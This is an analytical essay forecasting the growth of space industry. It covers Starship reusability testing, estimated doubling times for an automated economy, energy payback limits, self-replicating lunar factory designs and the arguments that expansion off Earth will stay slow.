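Here r is the number of rounds, b the weeks needed to build each revised ship, k the number of flights needed to learn how the shield wears, and τ the weeks between flights of the same ship. All the inputs below are illustrative.

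| Case | Rounds | Weeks to build | Flights per round | Weeks between flights | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5 | 4 | 20 | 2 | 220 |
| AI predicts wear from early flights | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 33 |
| AI can't predict wear | 5 | 1 | 20 | 2 | 205 |
| AI can't predict wear, but robots prepare ships in two days | 5 | 1 | 20 | 0.3 | 34 |

The programme goes almost seven times as fast if AI can predict wear, but faster design and building alone would save only 7% of the time. Quick turnaround between flights would make up nearly all the difference, so AI could shorten the programme even if the sceptics are right that it can't predict wear. However, a two-day turnaround requires a shield that needs little repair, which is what the programme is trying to develop. Without AI, the programme would take 36 years at 131 days between flights, Starship's shortest booster turnaround so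 far.

Flying several ships at once might reduce the number of rounds, but none would reach its 20th flight any sooner. Once the design is settled, ten ships flying every two weeks could complete 299 flights in 60 weeks, while one ship would need more than 11 years. But each of the ten would have flown only about 30 times, so the flights would provide little evidence about a ship's hundredth flight.

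The optimists' case is stronger for engines, which engineers can fire cheaply on the ground and fly 39 at a time. For heat shields, the sceptics' assumption is safer until SpaceX has flown the same ship many times. The upper stage that the tower caught in November is the first that engineers can examine on land after a return from orbit, and they may learn more from it than from any amount of further simulation.

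Cargo flights can start before a rocket reaches 99% reliability. If a company loses one load in ten, the cost of each delivered kilogram rises by only 11%, and every successful delivery also counts as a trial. But investigations after failures delay later launches. Suppose a company could launch 100 times a year, but each failure grounds its rocket for 52 days, as Flight 12's did. It would manage about 41 launches a year at 90% reliability and about 88 at 99%. The FAA can let flights resume before an investigation ends if it finds no danger to the public, so the company could lose fewer launches than this.

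## Replacing today's growth rate with that of an automated economy

Every growth rate used so far comes from an economy that depends on human workers. A company that wants to double its rocket output can buy more machines, but it also has to find more welders, technicians and drivers, and the world's workforce grows by only about 1% a year. If robots could do that work, factories could build their own workers. Growth would then depend on how quickly the machines could make copies of themselves, and a forecaster could not estimate that rate by adding a few percentage points to the launch industry's past growth.

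The two main attempts to estimate the growth rate of an automated economy are a 2025 research note by Forethought and *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving.

### Forethought's three stages

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example through phones that watch what they do and give advice. Forethought expects this stage to raise physical output about tenfold, possibly within a few years. The estimate rests partly on evidence that the best workers within a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average, and the best firms about three times the average. Tenfold looks high, because the best firms are partly those with the best workers, so these two gains overlap, and because moving office staff into manual work can't double output without more machines or more shifts.

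The second stage is robot factories that build more robot factories. Forethought estimates in two ways that the number of robots would at first double in about a year:

- **From factories.** US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to produce as much as they own. Running day and night roughly cancels the cost of labour, which this leaves out, and better management by AI brings the figure down to a year or less.
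- **From wages.** A robot that works around the clock, at twice the average worker's pace, does $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But doubling the robot population also means building new factories, and building them fast, which raises the estimate to one or two years. Free AI planning then lowers it to about one.

Forethought considers the wage estimate less reliable. The factory estimate is also incomplete, because the $5.4 trillion excludes the mines and power stations that manufacturers depend on. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

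Growth would speed up as robots got cheaper to make. If the doubling time starts at a year and halves after every three doublings, nine doublings take just over five years instead of nine.

The third stage is nanotechnology, or very small machines that assemble things at the atomic scale. Small things are quicker to build, and even rats, which have to grow a brain and a body, can double their numbers in about six weeks. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses the case for doubling every week, but the evidence is thin. Forethought also extended experience curves until robots used 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, which would take a billion times as many robots as today. The resulting doubling times ran from a few days down to less than a second, a range that includes answers too extreme for the method to be much use in estimating dates.

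### Binder's input-output tables

Binder's first argument closes the gap in the factory estimate by counting the whole supply chain:

1. Take the US government's tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others.
2. Add the buildings and equipment each industry holds, and how fast they wear out.
3. Replace the workers with robots at $30,000 each and with computing hardware.
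4. Reinvest all output, and find the mix of industries that grows fastest.

In symbols, the last step finds the largest g for which

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of every industry, A the inputs used up per dollar of output, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, K the equipment and buildings needed, and g the growth rate. Suppose an economy makes a single product. Each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of inputs, wears out 10 cents of machines and needs 70 cents of machines in place. The other 50 cents can go into new machines, so g is 0.5 / 0.7, or 0.71 a year. The doubling time, ln 2 / g, is just under a year.

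The table converts the results in *The AI Industrial Explosion* into doubling times in years. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, except that only the first row assumes free labour.

| Assumption added | Present working hours | Day and night, with maintenance | No downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
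| Mining and energy get more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Buildings take six months to become useful, equipment one month | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The usual summary, a doubling "roughly every year", fits the middle of this table. The last row matters more than its position suggests, because people will want to consume some of the output rather than reinvest it all. Binder, however, expects competition between countries and companies to keep reinvestment high.

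These rates also assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries, with machinery at 17% of output instead of today's 1%. Reaching that mix takes time. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

However, the tables describe production designed for expensive human labour. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* adjusts for this by removing offices and other things that only human workers need, allowing cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and bringing back older methods that used more labour and less equipment. The doubling time then falls to between four and eight months.

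### The energy payback limit

Binder's second argument looks for a speed limit. A power system's energy payback time is how long it must run to produce the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than they can pay for their own replacement and expansion:

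g ≤ 1 / E, so the doubling time is at least E · ln 2

E is the payback time, so a payback time of ten days allows a doubling every seven days at best. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the payback time at 1.6 years for an economy run on today's solar farms, so such an economy could not double in much less than 13 months.

Most of the material in today's solar panels is there to make them last for decades. Binder instead designs a system with a thin plastic film that lasts a year, storage, and 1,000 km of power lines. Its payback time is 10.4 days, which would allow doubling in about a week. Counting the energy used to build the factories raises that to 13 days, and counting the time to build everything raises it to 16.

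This is only the limit that energy sets on growth. In Binder's model of present production methods, making energy free shortens the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel then limit growth. Binder says that vehicles, robots and chips may be even harder to multiply. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would also run out before the film supplied 100 terawatts, about five and a half times present world power. At 16 days per doubling, the film's output would grow from present world power to that level in about 40 days. Binder thinks seawater could supply the iodine and that designs without caesium should be possible, but nobody has built those either.

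### What the tables leave out

**New capital goods.** The 2017 tables have no robot industry, so Binder models one as a mix of 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. In the series, making robots ten times as expensive and having them need ten times as much computing cuts the growth rate by about 40%, which lengthens the doubling time at present hours from 1.2 years to 2.1. His article, however, says that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth.

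**Materials.** Metals are a small problem, since mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is a bigger one, because a fourfold expansion would use up most of the reserves. Binder says switching to solar and nuclear power at today's costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

**Permits.** The faster estimates assume that AGI eliminates all regulatory time. They also ignore order backlogs for aircraft and turbines, on the grounds that time in a queue is not building time. Forethought, introducing a podcast with Binder, says that annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation. That is roughly right if regulation only causes delay. With an average wait of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the economy in the second row of the table, running day and night, would still double every 18 months. But regulation can also cap output. Starship's permits allow 69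 flights a year. If flights started at five a year and doubled annually, they would reach that cap in less than four years and then stop growing until officials raised it.

**Detail within industries.** The tables cover 398 industries, but the figures for buildings and equipment cover only about 70 broader groups. Rockets share a group with airliners, ships and trains, so the model gives rocket factories the same equipment needs as shipyards. Such averaging doesn't always raise estimated growth, since a version with 45 industries gives slower growth for the US than the detailed one. But it can hide a bottleneck. When a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chips would be the bottleneck, Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment needed, but said he had not looked into it in detail and might be missing a shortage inside a larger industry.

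### Possible or likely?

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a forum post sharing the same podcast, Grilo (2026) accepts that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but thinks they "say very little about its likelihood". That seems right, because the calculation assumes full automation and gives no probability or date for it.

The disagreement with economists is over the same point. Jones and Tonetti expect AI to add only a few per cent to output by 2040 because they work from the past pace of automation, while Binder starts from an economy that is already fully automated. He says that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen.

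Binder argues that even if automation were partial and people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He expects AI to have automated the last task by then. But 20-fold growth is only 4.3 doublings, and the remaining task might be one like inspecting rocket engines, which workers from other fields would need years of training to do.

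### Would rockets keep up?

Binder's fastest-growing economy makes only things that help it make more things. It would build rockets only if hardware in orbit made up for the resources put into it faster than hardware on the ground, and his energy argument suggests that orbital hardware is at a disadvantage. Starship burns about 550 megajoules of methane for each kilogram of cargo, and producing the oxygen takes about 70 more. At the 100 kilowatts per tonne that SpaceX hopes for, a kilogram of satellite needs 72 days to generate that much energy. With Forethought's heavier data-center design, it needs ten months. If orbital power had to supply the energy for its own launches, it could not double faster than every seven weeks with the lighter hardware, or every seven months with the heavier, even if making the satellites took no energy. This limit wouldn't matter at first, while power stations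 on the ground could easily supply the energy.

Space hardware could also grow faster than the rest of the economy, because it starts so small. A tenfold rise in its share of output would add 3.3 doublings, and a tenfold fall would remove as many. The economy's growth rate is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for launch, but a forecaster who uses it also assumes that the owners of the robots will keep spending the same share of output on space.

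### How long to a million tonnes a year

If yearly tonnage M₀ doubles every T years, it reaches M after

t = T · log₂(M / M₀)

The latest full-year figure from BryceTech is 2,712 tonnes, for 2025. A million tonnes is 369 times as much, or 8.5 doublings.

The recent growth rate depends on the period measured. Jonathan's Space Pages, a catalogue kept by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, gives 2,539 tonnes for 2024, and its *Satellite statistics* gives 3,194 tonnes for 2025. That is 26% growth, or a doubling every three years. BryceTech's quarterly figures show growth of only 6.5% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

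| Growth of yearly tonnage | Doubling time | Years to a million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% a year, as in early 2026 | 11 years | 94 |
| 26% a year, as in 2025 | 3 years | 26 |
| Doubling every year | 1 year | 8.5 |
| Doubling every six months | 0.5 years | 4.3 |

The choice of growth rate affects the timeline far more than the choice of starting total. McDowell's total for 2025 is 18% higher than BryceTech's, but starting from it would shorten the timeline by only three months if the total doubled every year.

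Launch tonnage grew as fast in 2025 as the slowest automated economy in Binder's table, so switching to an automated economy's growth rate doesn't guarantee an earlier date. But today's industry could keep up 26% a year only by growing much faster than the rest of the economy. If the world economy grew by 3% a year, tonnes launched per dollar of world output would have to rise about 170-fold by the time launches reached a million tonnes. In an automated economy that doubled every three years, launch could grow at the same speed without taking a larger share of output.

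American aircraft production during the Second World War is a precedent for doubling every year, but it doubled about five and a half times, not eight and a half.

### A late start or a slow rate?

A delay of d years before fast growth begins adds d years to the total, while a longer doubling time adds the extra time once for each doubling. The table assumes that tonnage stays flat during the delay.

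| Target (tonnes a year) | Doublings | Every year, starting now | Every year, after a 5-year delay | Every 3 years, starting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 1.9 years | 6.9 years | 5.6 years |
| 1 million | 8.5 | 8.5 years | 13.5 years | 26 years |
| 10 million | 11.8 | 11.8 years | 16.8 years | 36 years |

The five-year delay adds more time than the slower growth rate when the target is 10,000 tonnes, but far less when it is a million. If launches kept growing by 26% a year during the delay, reaching a million tonnes would take about 12 years instead of 13.5. Binder's transition has a similar effect to a delay. If launches followed his path for electricity, in which the first doubling takes four years, the second takes two and each later one takes one, they would reach a million tonnes in 12.5 years.

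Delaying AGI by a year postpones the date of reaching a million tonnes by as much as adding six weeks to the doubling time would. If the number of robots in an automated economy doubles every twelve months instead of every eight, that date moves back by less than three years, while forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades.

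## Choosing between launching from Earth and building from materials in space

The forecasts so far cover only mass launched from Earth by rocket. The alternative is in-space bootstrapping, which means landing a small set of machines, called the seed, on the Moon or an asteroid, where they use sunlight to make more machines from local rock and ice. If that works, how fast the machines multiply matters more than how fast launches grow.

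The time needed to launch the target tonnage is that tonnage divided by the tonnage launched per year. The time a seed needs to reach the target is its doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, plus any delay before it starts work. The table uses a target of a million tonnes and a launch rate of 45,600 tonnes a year, which is what the 456 Starship flights a year from Texas that SpaceX has requested could carry.

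| Route to a million tonnes | Years |
|---|---|
| Launching 45,600 tonnes a year to low Earth orbit | 22 |
| 100-tonne seed, doubling every year | 13 |
| 100-tonne seed, doubling every two years | 27 |
| 100-tonne seed, doubling every five years | 66 |

A seed that doubles yearly could start more than eight years late and still reach the target mass sooner than launching from Earth would, but one that doubles every two years would be slower than launching even if it started today. The faster option also depends on the size of the target. Launching is faster than even yearly doubling for targets below about 570,000 tonnes, but ten million tonnes would take 219 years to launch and only 17 to grow with yearly doubling.

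According to *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), landing one tonne near the lunar poles requires putting about four tonnes in low Earth orbit. At that ratio, the same flights would take 88 years to land a million tonnes on the Moon.

This comparison is unfair to rockets in one way, because an economy that could double a lunar factory every year could probably double its launch industry every year too. Starting from today's 2,800 tonnes a year, launches would then deliver a million tonnes in about eight years, five years sooner than the 100-tonne seed, because the launch industry starts out so much bigger. Building from local materials is faster only if something stops launches from growing. Permits could stop that growth early on, and fuel eventually would. At 11 kg of methane per kilogram of cargo, launching a billion tonnes a year would take nearly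 four times the world's present production of natural gas.

### NASA's lunar factory

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes how NASA came to study self-replicating equipment. In 1979 a working group asked how long 100 tonnes of equipment on the Moon would need to make a million tonnes of solar cells. It would need 6,000 years if it only made solar cells, but less than 20 if it first copied itself.

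NASA followed this up with a summer study in 1980. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the study's design, a 100-tonne seed that unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots melt the soil into basalt slabs for a floor, and mining robots bring in more soil. A chemical plant separates it into elements, and other machines turn those into parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. Computers control the whole system. The 100 tonnes is a round number, since the component estimates add up to between 63 and 146 tonnes.

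Freitas and Gilbreath write that the factory, which NASA never funded, could reach an output of about a million tonnes a year in ten years. According to their growth table, these are working years, each equal to two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stops during the two-week lunar night. The ten-year figure also assumes that all the machines on the site work together on the next copy, so that the factory grows about 2.7-fold each working year. If each factory builds only its own copy, output after 20 calendar years is 51,200 tonnes a year, and it takes about 29 calendar years to pass a million.

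Another workshop that year was more optimistic. SSI's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a 37-tonne installation that could copy its processing plant, machine shop and electromagnetic launcher in 90 days. Copying these main machines is much easier than copying every part of the installation.

### A smaller seed

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan, first published in 2013, that starts with only 7.7 tonnes of machines. This first set can't copy itself. It makes a cruder second set from poor alloys, which weighs 2.5 times as much for the same job. Each later generation builds a better one, and each step takes two years. People on Earth operate the robots at first, and the robots gradually become autonomous.

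In the fast version, rockets land a total of 41 tonnes, and the Moon ends up with as much as 40,000 tonnes of machinery and 100,000 humanoid robots. In the slow version, they land 12 tonnes, and the Moon ends up with 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 robots. Over the plan's 20 years or so, the machinery doubles on average every 19 months in the fast version and every four and a half years in the slow one.

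The result depends heavily on a few inputs. The fast version needs 3D printers that each make half a kilogram an hour, while commercial ones at the time made 0.10 to 0.15. With printers that slow, each generation could take ten years. Reducing the share of time with sunlight from 70% to 40% makes the final industry less than a tenth as large. Metzger and colleagues also leave out the cost of developing the machines and of paying people to operate them. They predict that the industry would overtake US energy use within another 11 years, but they assume that it triples every year, which is much faster than its average growth up to that point.

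### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes the most ambitious scheme, to show that humanity could power probes to other galaxies. Machines would dismantle Mercury and turn half of it into solar collectors around the Sun, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. The collectors would turn a third of the sunlight that hits them into usable power, a tenth of that power would launch material off the planet, and each batch would take five years to become working collectors. Mercury would be gone after 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

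The five years are the delay for each batch, not the doubling time. Surrounding the Sun takes about 55 doublings of the original square kilometre, or one every eight months if the total time includes the last batch's five years. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can automate any task they can perform, including building new factories. They say the details hardly matter as long as the feedback loop works.

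Heat does seem to matter. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, lifting Mercury's mass out of its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and processing and losses take nine times as much. If all of that became heat on the planet during the last four years of their 31-year schedule, the surface would have to reach about 13,000°C to radiate it away. Even 1% of it would mean nearly 4,000°C, far too hot for mining machines. They mention cooling the core as a worry but include no limit for it. Machines could process the rock in orbit instead, where they could spread out their radiators, but 31 years looks much too short.

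The table compares the three designs. The doubling times for the last two are averages implied by their start and end points.

| Design | Seed | Doubling time | Made locally | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas and Gilbreath | 100 tonnes | 2 years, or 1.4 if all machines cooperate | Everything in principle, 90–95% as a cheaper option | Full |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes, with 4 to 33 more later | 1.6 to 4.6 years | Electronics rise from 90% to 100% over the last four generations | Remote control, then nearly full |
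| Armstrong and Sandberg | 1 km² of solar panels, plus mining machines of unstated mass | About 8 months | Everything | Full |

### Why the last few per cent are hardest

Closure is the share of an off-Earth factory's own mass or parts that it can make locally. Freitas and Gilbreath cite studies of space manufacturing that put achievable closure at 90–96%. They call the rest "vitamin parts", such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

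Rare elements are one reason for the difficulty. The soil a factory must process for each kilogram of product is:

R = O / (E · I)

O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction of the element that the plant recovers. Lunar soil in the dark plains is 13.2% iron, so at 93% recovery, a product that is half iron needs about 4 kg of soil per kilogram. The same soil contains only 14 parts per million of copper, so a product that is 1% copper needs about 750 kg of soil per kilogram. Engineers can avoid this problem by replacing copper wire with aluminium, which makes up nearly 7% of the soil.

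Freitas and Gilbreath found that more than 90% closure requires only 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram of product. Full closure requires 45 kg of soil per kilogram for a factory designed around 18 elements, and almost 3,000 kg for one that uses the 84 elements of American industry.

Machines that make parts need parts too. If each kind of part requires, on average, k new kinds of part in the machines that make it, a design with n kinds needs n / (1 − k) kinds in total. With 5,000 kinds in the design, the total is 10,000 if k is 0.5 and 50,000 if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Chips are the worst case. One of today's most advanced machines for printing circuits weighs about 150 tonnes, more than NASA's whole seed, and it needs extremely pure materials and optics that only a few companies can make. Metzger and colleagues plan to build cruder machines on the Moon.

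### How imports grow

A factory with closure c needs 1 − c tonnes from Earth for each tonne it adds, so its imports double each time the factory doubles in mass. Once it needs more than rockets can deliver, its growth stops being exponential. The table assumes a 100-tonne seed factory that doubles every year and the same 456 Starship flights, which can land 11,400 tonnes a year on the Moon.

| Closure | Total imports for a million tonnes | Years to a million tonnes | Years to ten million tonnes |
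|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None after the seed | 13 | 17 |
| 99% | 10,000 tonnes | 13 | 21 |
| 96% | 40,000 tonnes | 14 | 46 |
| 90% | 100,000 tonnes | 18 | 97 |
| 50% | 500,000 tonnes | 51 | 446 |

For a million tonnes, a factory that imports all its chips does nearly as well as one that makes everything itself. Making everything on the Moon becomes important only at a much larger scale, so the lunar industry has time to learn how to make chips.

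Metzger and colleagues are more worried about imports. They expect even the chips to become too expensive to launch within a few decades, but they wrote when launching a kilogram to low Earth orbit cost about $10,000. If space industry made 99% of its mass from local materials, growing from half a million tonnes to a million would take 5,000 tonnes of imports, which would require launching 20,000 tonnes to low Earth orbit. That would cost $200 billion at $10,000 per kilogram and $4 billion at $200.

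Cheap launch also makes a heavier seed factory affordable. Starting with 10,000 tonnes instead of 100 skips 6.6 doublings, which saves more than six years if the factory doubles every year and 33 years if it doubles every five. At $200 per kilogram, launching the 10,000 tonnes and its landing propellant to low Earth orbit would cost $8 billion. So launch trends affect how soon a lunar industry starts, even if they stop mattering later.

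### Rocket propellant from lunar ice

A company could begin with a much simpler product than machinery. The Moon's polar craters contain ice, and a plant could split the water into hydrogen and oxygen for rockets. *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* looks at seven earlier studies of this business, four of them favourable and three not, and traces most of the disagreement to two ratios:

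- **Transport cost, G.** This is the cost of getting a kilogram of equipment to the Moon, divided by the cost of launching a kilogram of propellant to low Earth orbit.
- **Output per mass of equipment, φ.** This is how many kilograms of propellant each kilogram of equipment makes over its life.

If x is the price of a kilogram of equipment divided by that launch cost, buying and delivering the equipment adds (x + G) / φ times that launch cost to the cost of each kilogram of propellant. Wages and interest add to this.

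In their pessimistic 2007 study, Charania and DePascuale assumed expensive government rockets (G = 65) and equipment with a φ of 26.5, so delivering the equipment cost 2.4 times as much per kilogram of propellant as launching the propellant from Earth. They also assumed soil with 1% ice, but a NASA probe later found at least 5%, which could raise φ fivefold. Pelech and colleagues got a φ of only 3.7 for strip mining, partly because they scaled their digger from heavy machines used on Earth. Two favourable studies avoided digging by using a tent over the ice to catch vapour as the ground warms. This needs so little equipment that φ is 442 or 534. With G at 6, delivering the equipment costs just over 1% as much as launching the propellant from Earth.

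In this analysis, the break-even φ is about 35. In the baseline case, lunar propellant is cheaper near the Moon than propellant launched from Earth, starting in the first year of production. In low Earth orbit, it becomes cheaper after roughly 15 to 23 years. Interest makes up 82% of the cost in the first year, so a government could reduce the cost a great deal by sharing the risk.

The paper concludes that lunar propellant can compete however cheap launch becomes, but this holds only if lunar equipment gets cheaper too. If equipment costs $10,000 per kilogram, G is 6 and φ is 35, then with launch at $2,000 per kilogram, the equipment adds 0.31 launch costs to each kilogram of propellant. With launch at $100, x rises from 5 to 100 and the equipment adds 3.0, so propellant from Earth is much cheaper. The tent design would still add only 0.24 if it works as well as its designers expect.

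Asteroid mining depends on a similar ratio. Hein, Matheson and Fries (2018), in *A Techno-Economic Analysis of Asteroid Mining*, show that the kilograms of material returned per kilogram of spacecraft must exceed the cost of producing and transporting each kilogram of spacecraft, divided by the material's price per kilogram. If a spacecraft costs $15,000 per kilogram to build and deliver, and water sells for $1,000 per kilogram in orbit, the spacecraft must return more than 15 times its own mass in water to recover those costs, and more still to cover operations and development. Hein and colleagues also find that it helps to send several spacecraft per mission and to launch missions in quick succession.

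### SpaceX's plans and the record so far

SpaceX wants to do far more in space than make propellant. In February 2026, Musk said the company was now aiming to build a self-growing city on the Moon, possibly within ten years.

Its long-run goal of adding a terawatt of computing a year, which it also ties to the Moon, would require about ten million tonnes of satellites a year. If lunar factories made their own mass in satellites each year, a 100-tonne seed factory would first have to double almost 17 times. That would take 17 years at one doubling a year, or 33 at the two-year pace of NASA's design. Computing satellites also contain many of the parts that are hardest to make. If 5% of their mass came from Earth, imports would be half a million tonnes a year, about 180 times what the world launches now.

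By comparison, machines have made only tiny amounts of anything from local materials off Earth. Between 2021 and 2023, an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from Martian air. NASA's lunar factory would have to make that mass of machinery every 40 seconds. Astronauts on the International Space Station have printed plastic parts since 2014 and metal ones since 2024, but from material brought from Earth. In March 2025 a NASA drill reached the Moon's south polar region to look for ice, but its lander tipped over and the drill never entered the ground. Nobody has yet made metal, a solar cell or a machine part from lunar soil on the Moon, and Starship has not landed there.

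If Musk's ten-year schedule for the city slipped by the same ratio as SLS did, it would take 19 years, until about 2045. Even that is optimistic, because SLS used engines and boosters that NASA had flown for decades, whereas nobody has built a working self-growing factory, even on Earth.

### Which missing steps would AI supply?

All three designs depend on automation that didn't exist when they were written, and this is where AI helps most. Metzger and colleagues expected robots to reach the level of a lizard by 2020 and a mouse by 2030, with human-like reasoning only by 2050. Instead, AI has become good at reasoning while robots still can't use their hands reliably. That order is useful for the Moon, because operating 100,000 robots around the clock from Earth, with one person per robot, would take more than 400,000 operators. AI could do that work from Earth despite the three-second signal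 delay, or on the Moon without it.

AI could also do much of the engineering needed for closure. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a procedure in which designers list every part, find the ones the factory can't make, add machines to make them, and then check the parts of those machines. They admit that this is cumbersome, but AI is good at long, well-defined searches of this kind, and it could redesign parts to avoid copper and other rare elements as it went.

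Some of the missing steps are physical, such as finding out where the ice is and how hard it is to dig. In the propellant analysis, the most serious doubt about the whole business is whether equipment will work reliably in abrasive lunar dust. AI can suggest better seals, but showing that they last five years takes either five years or an accelerated test that engineers trust. Progress in NASA's student lunar mining contest gives some grounds for optimism. In the first year nearly every robot got stuck in the simulated soil, but ten years later teams were building fully autonomous diggers on budgets of $5,000 to $10,000.

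Tests on Earth could settle much of the remaining uncertainty. A company could build a seed, feed it simulated lunar soil, and measure how much of itself it copies and how fast. Vacuum, low gravity and real lunar dust would still cause problems later, but the test would replace a guess about the doubling time with a measurement. Forecasters need that number most, because each extra year of doubling time delays the millionth tonne by 13 years.

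## Weighing the arguments that expansion stays slow

People who doubt that industry will spread quickly into space may mean that it will start late, grow slowly once it starts, or stop growing while still small. The table compares these three paths with a fast one, all starting from today's 2,800 tonnes launched a year. On the fast path, annual launch mass doubles every two years. The late path stays flat for ten years and then grows at the same rate, the slow path doubles every five years, and the small path follows the fast one until it reaches a ceiling of 50,000 tonnes a year.

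| Path | Tonnes a year after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Arguments that support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90,000 | 2.9 million | 92 million | |
| Starts late | 2,800 | 90,000 | 2.9 million | Earth is cheaper, AI spreads slowly, or a ban holds for a while |
| Grows slowly | 11,000 | 45,000 | 180,000 | A few slow steps set the pace |
| Stays small | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | Nothing off Earth is worth buying, or a ban lasts |

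After ten years, the expansion path that ends up smallest is well ahead of the paths that start late or grow slowly, so we can't tell from early launch figures which argument for slow expansion is right.

### Earth comes first

Forethought points out that companies in a hurry might burn Earth's oil and gas first, which would delay orbital data centers until after a large building boom on the ground. The same argument applies to other industries, since a factory on Earth needs no launch, has suppliers nearby, and can be repaired by people on site. Oil would run short fairly soon, but Binder expects coal and gas to last far longer and climate damage to limit their use before supply does. Building on Earth can also be very quick. According to Forethought, xAI got its Memphis data center running in 122 days.

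One reply to the argument that expansion stays slow is that growing energy use would eventually run out of land on Earth. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of solar-powered data centers would need 5,000 to 10,000 km² of land. At that density, solar farms on a tenth of the world's land would supply 150 to 300 terawatts, compared with about 18 terawatts of world energy use today.

Heat is the harder limit, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Adding 1% to that from nuclear or fossil power would eventually warm the planet by around 2°C, judging by the usual estimates for carbon dioxide. Forethought says energy use could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold, and warns of an uninhabitable Earth only if we produce significantly more energy than the Sun delivers. This is much too generous, because even a thousandfold increase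 would add 15% to the heat Earth absorbs. Solar farms could avoid this by using sunlight that already falls here, but at the density above they would need more than the planet's whole surface.

The table shows how soon growth would reach these limits, both at 2% a year and on Binder's path for electricity. On that path, electricity doubles in four years and again in the next two. Yearly doubling after that is the same assumption used earlier for launches.

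| Limit | Terawatts | Years at 2% growth | Years on Binder's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms on a tenth of all land | 150–300 | 110–140 | 7–8 |
| Waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight | 1,200 | 210 | 10 |
| A thousandfold increase in energy use | 18,000 | 350 | 14 |

The Earth-first argument is therefore very strong in a slow economy but holds for only about a decade in a fast one. It suggests that space industry will start late, but gives little reason to expect it to stay small, since the Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. However, an economy that reaches Earth's limits could stop growing instead of moving into space.

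Local opposition could push companies to move computing into orbit long before heat does. Forethought cites an industry tracker's estimate that local resistance had blocked or delayed $98 billion of US data-center projects by mid-2025, and waits for a grid connection can reach five years. But launches also need permission. Forethought gives a ceiling of 145 Starship flights a year, which seems to include 76 that the FAA has yet to approve, and estimates that those flights could carry only about half a gigawatt of computing. It thinks the ceiling would have to rise at least 35-fold for orbital computing to matter.

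Data centers will probably provide the first real evidence on whether the Earth-first argument holds. If launch falls below $100 per kilogram and companies in a hurry still choose gas turbines on Earth, the argument is right for now. It probably won't hold much longer once companies start paying extra for orbit because they can't get sites on Earth.

### Nothing off Earth is worth buying

Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, set out to write an optimistic book about space settlement but changed their minds. Their book, *A City on Mars*, argues that "there is no urgent need to settle space" and that overcoming the obstacles will probably take centuries. In Lux Capital's *Astronauts all lie*, Zach Weinersmith says people could make money on Mars by providing services to governments, but calls the idea of making money by going there "basically silly". He told 80,000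 Hours that he has become even more cynical about asteroid mining since the couple first wrote about it.

Much of their case concerns human bodies. In The Museum of Flight's *Are space stations maybe a bad idea*, Kelly Weinersmith explains that by a city they meant a place where people work and raise children who later have children of their own. Nobody knows whether people can safely have children in low gravity. Without recycling, a settler needs roughly 5 kg of food, water and oxygen a day, or about 4 tonnes for the 26 months between departures to Mars. Robots avoid both problems, though they need power and spare parts.

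Two of the objections do apply to machines, and one of them is legal. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory, and Reactor's *Radioactive wastelands and also legal wrangling*, a review of the book, describes the remaining rules as ambiguous enough to risk war in a rush for the best parts of the Moon. This objection applies to mining robots because they would compete for the same few craters that human miners would.

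The other obstacle is the lack of anything to sell. A robot on Mars has as little to offer buyers on Earth as a person on Mars does. Even computing, whose results cost almost nothing to send home, would be better placed in Earth orbit, where the delay is a fraction of a second instead of many minutes. A company that needed no outside buyers would also have little reason to build on Mars while it had room closer to Earth.

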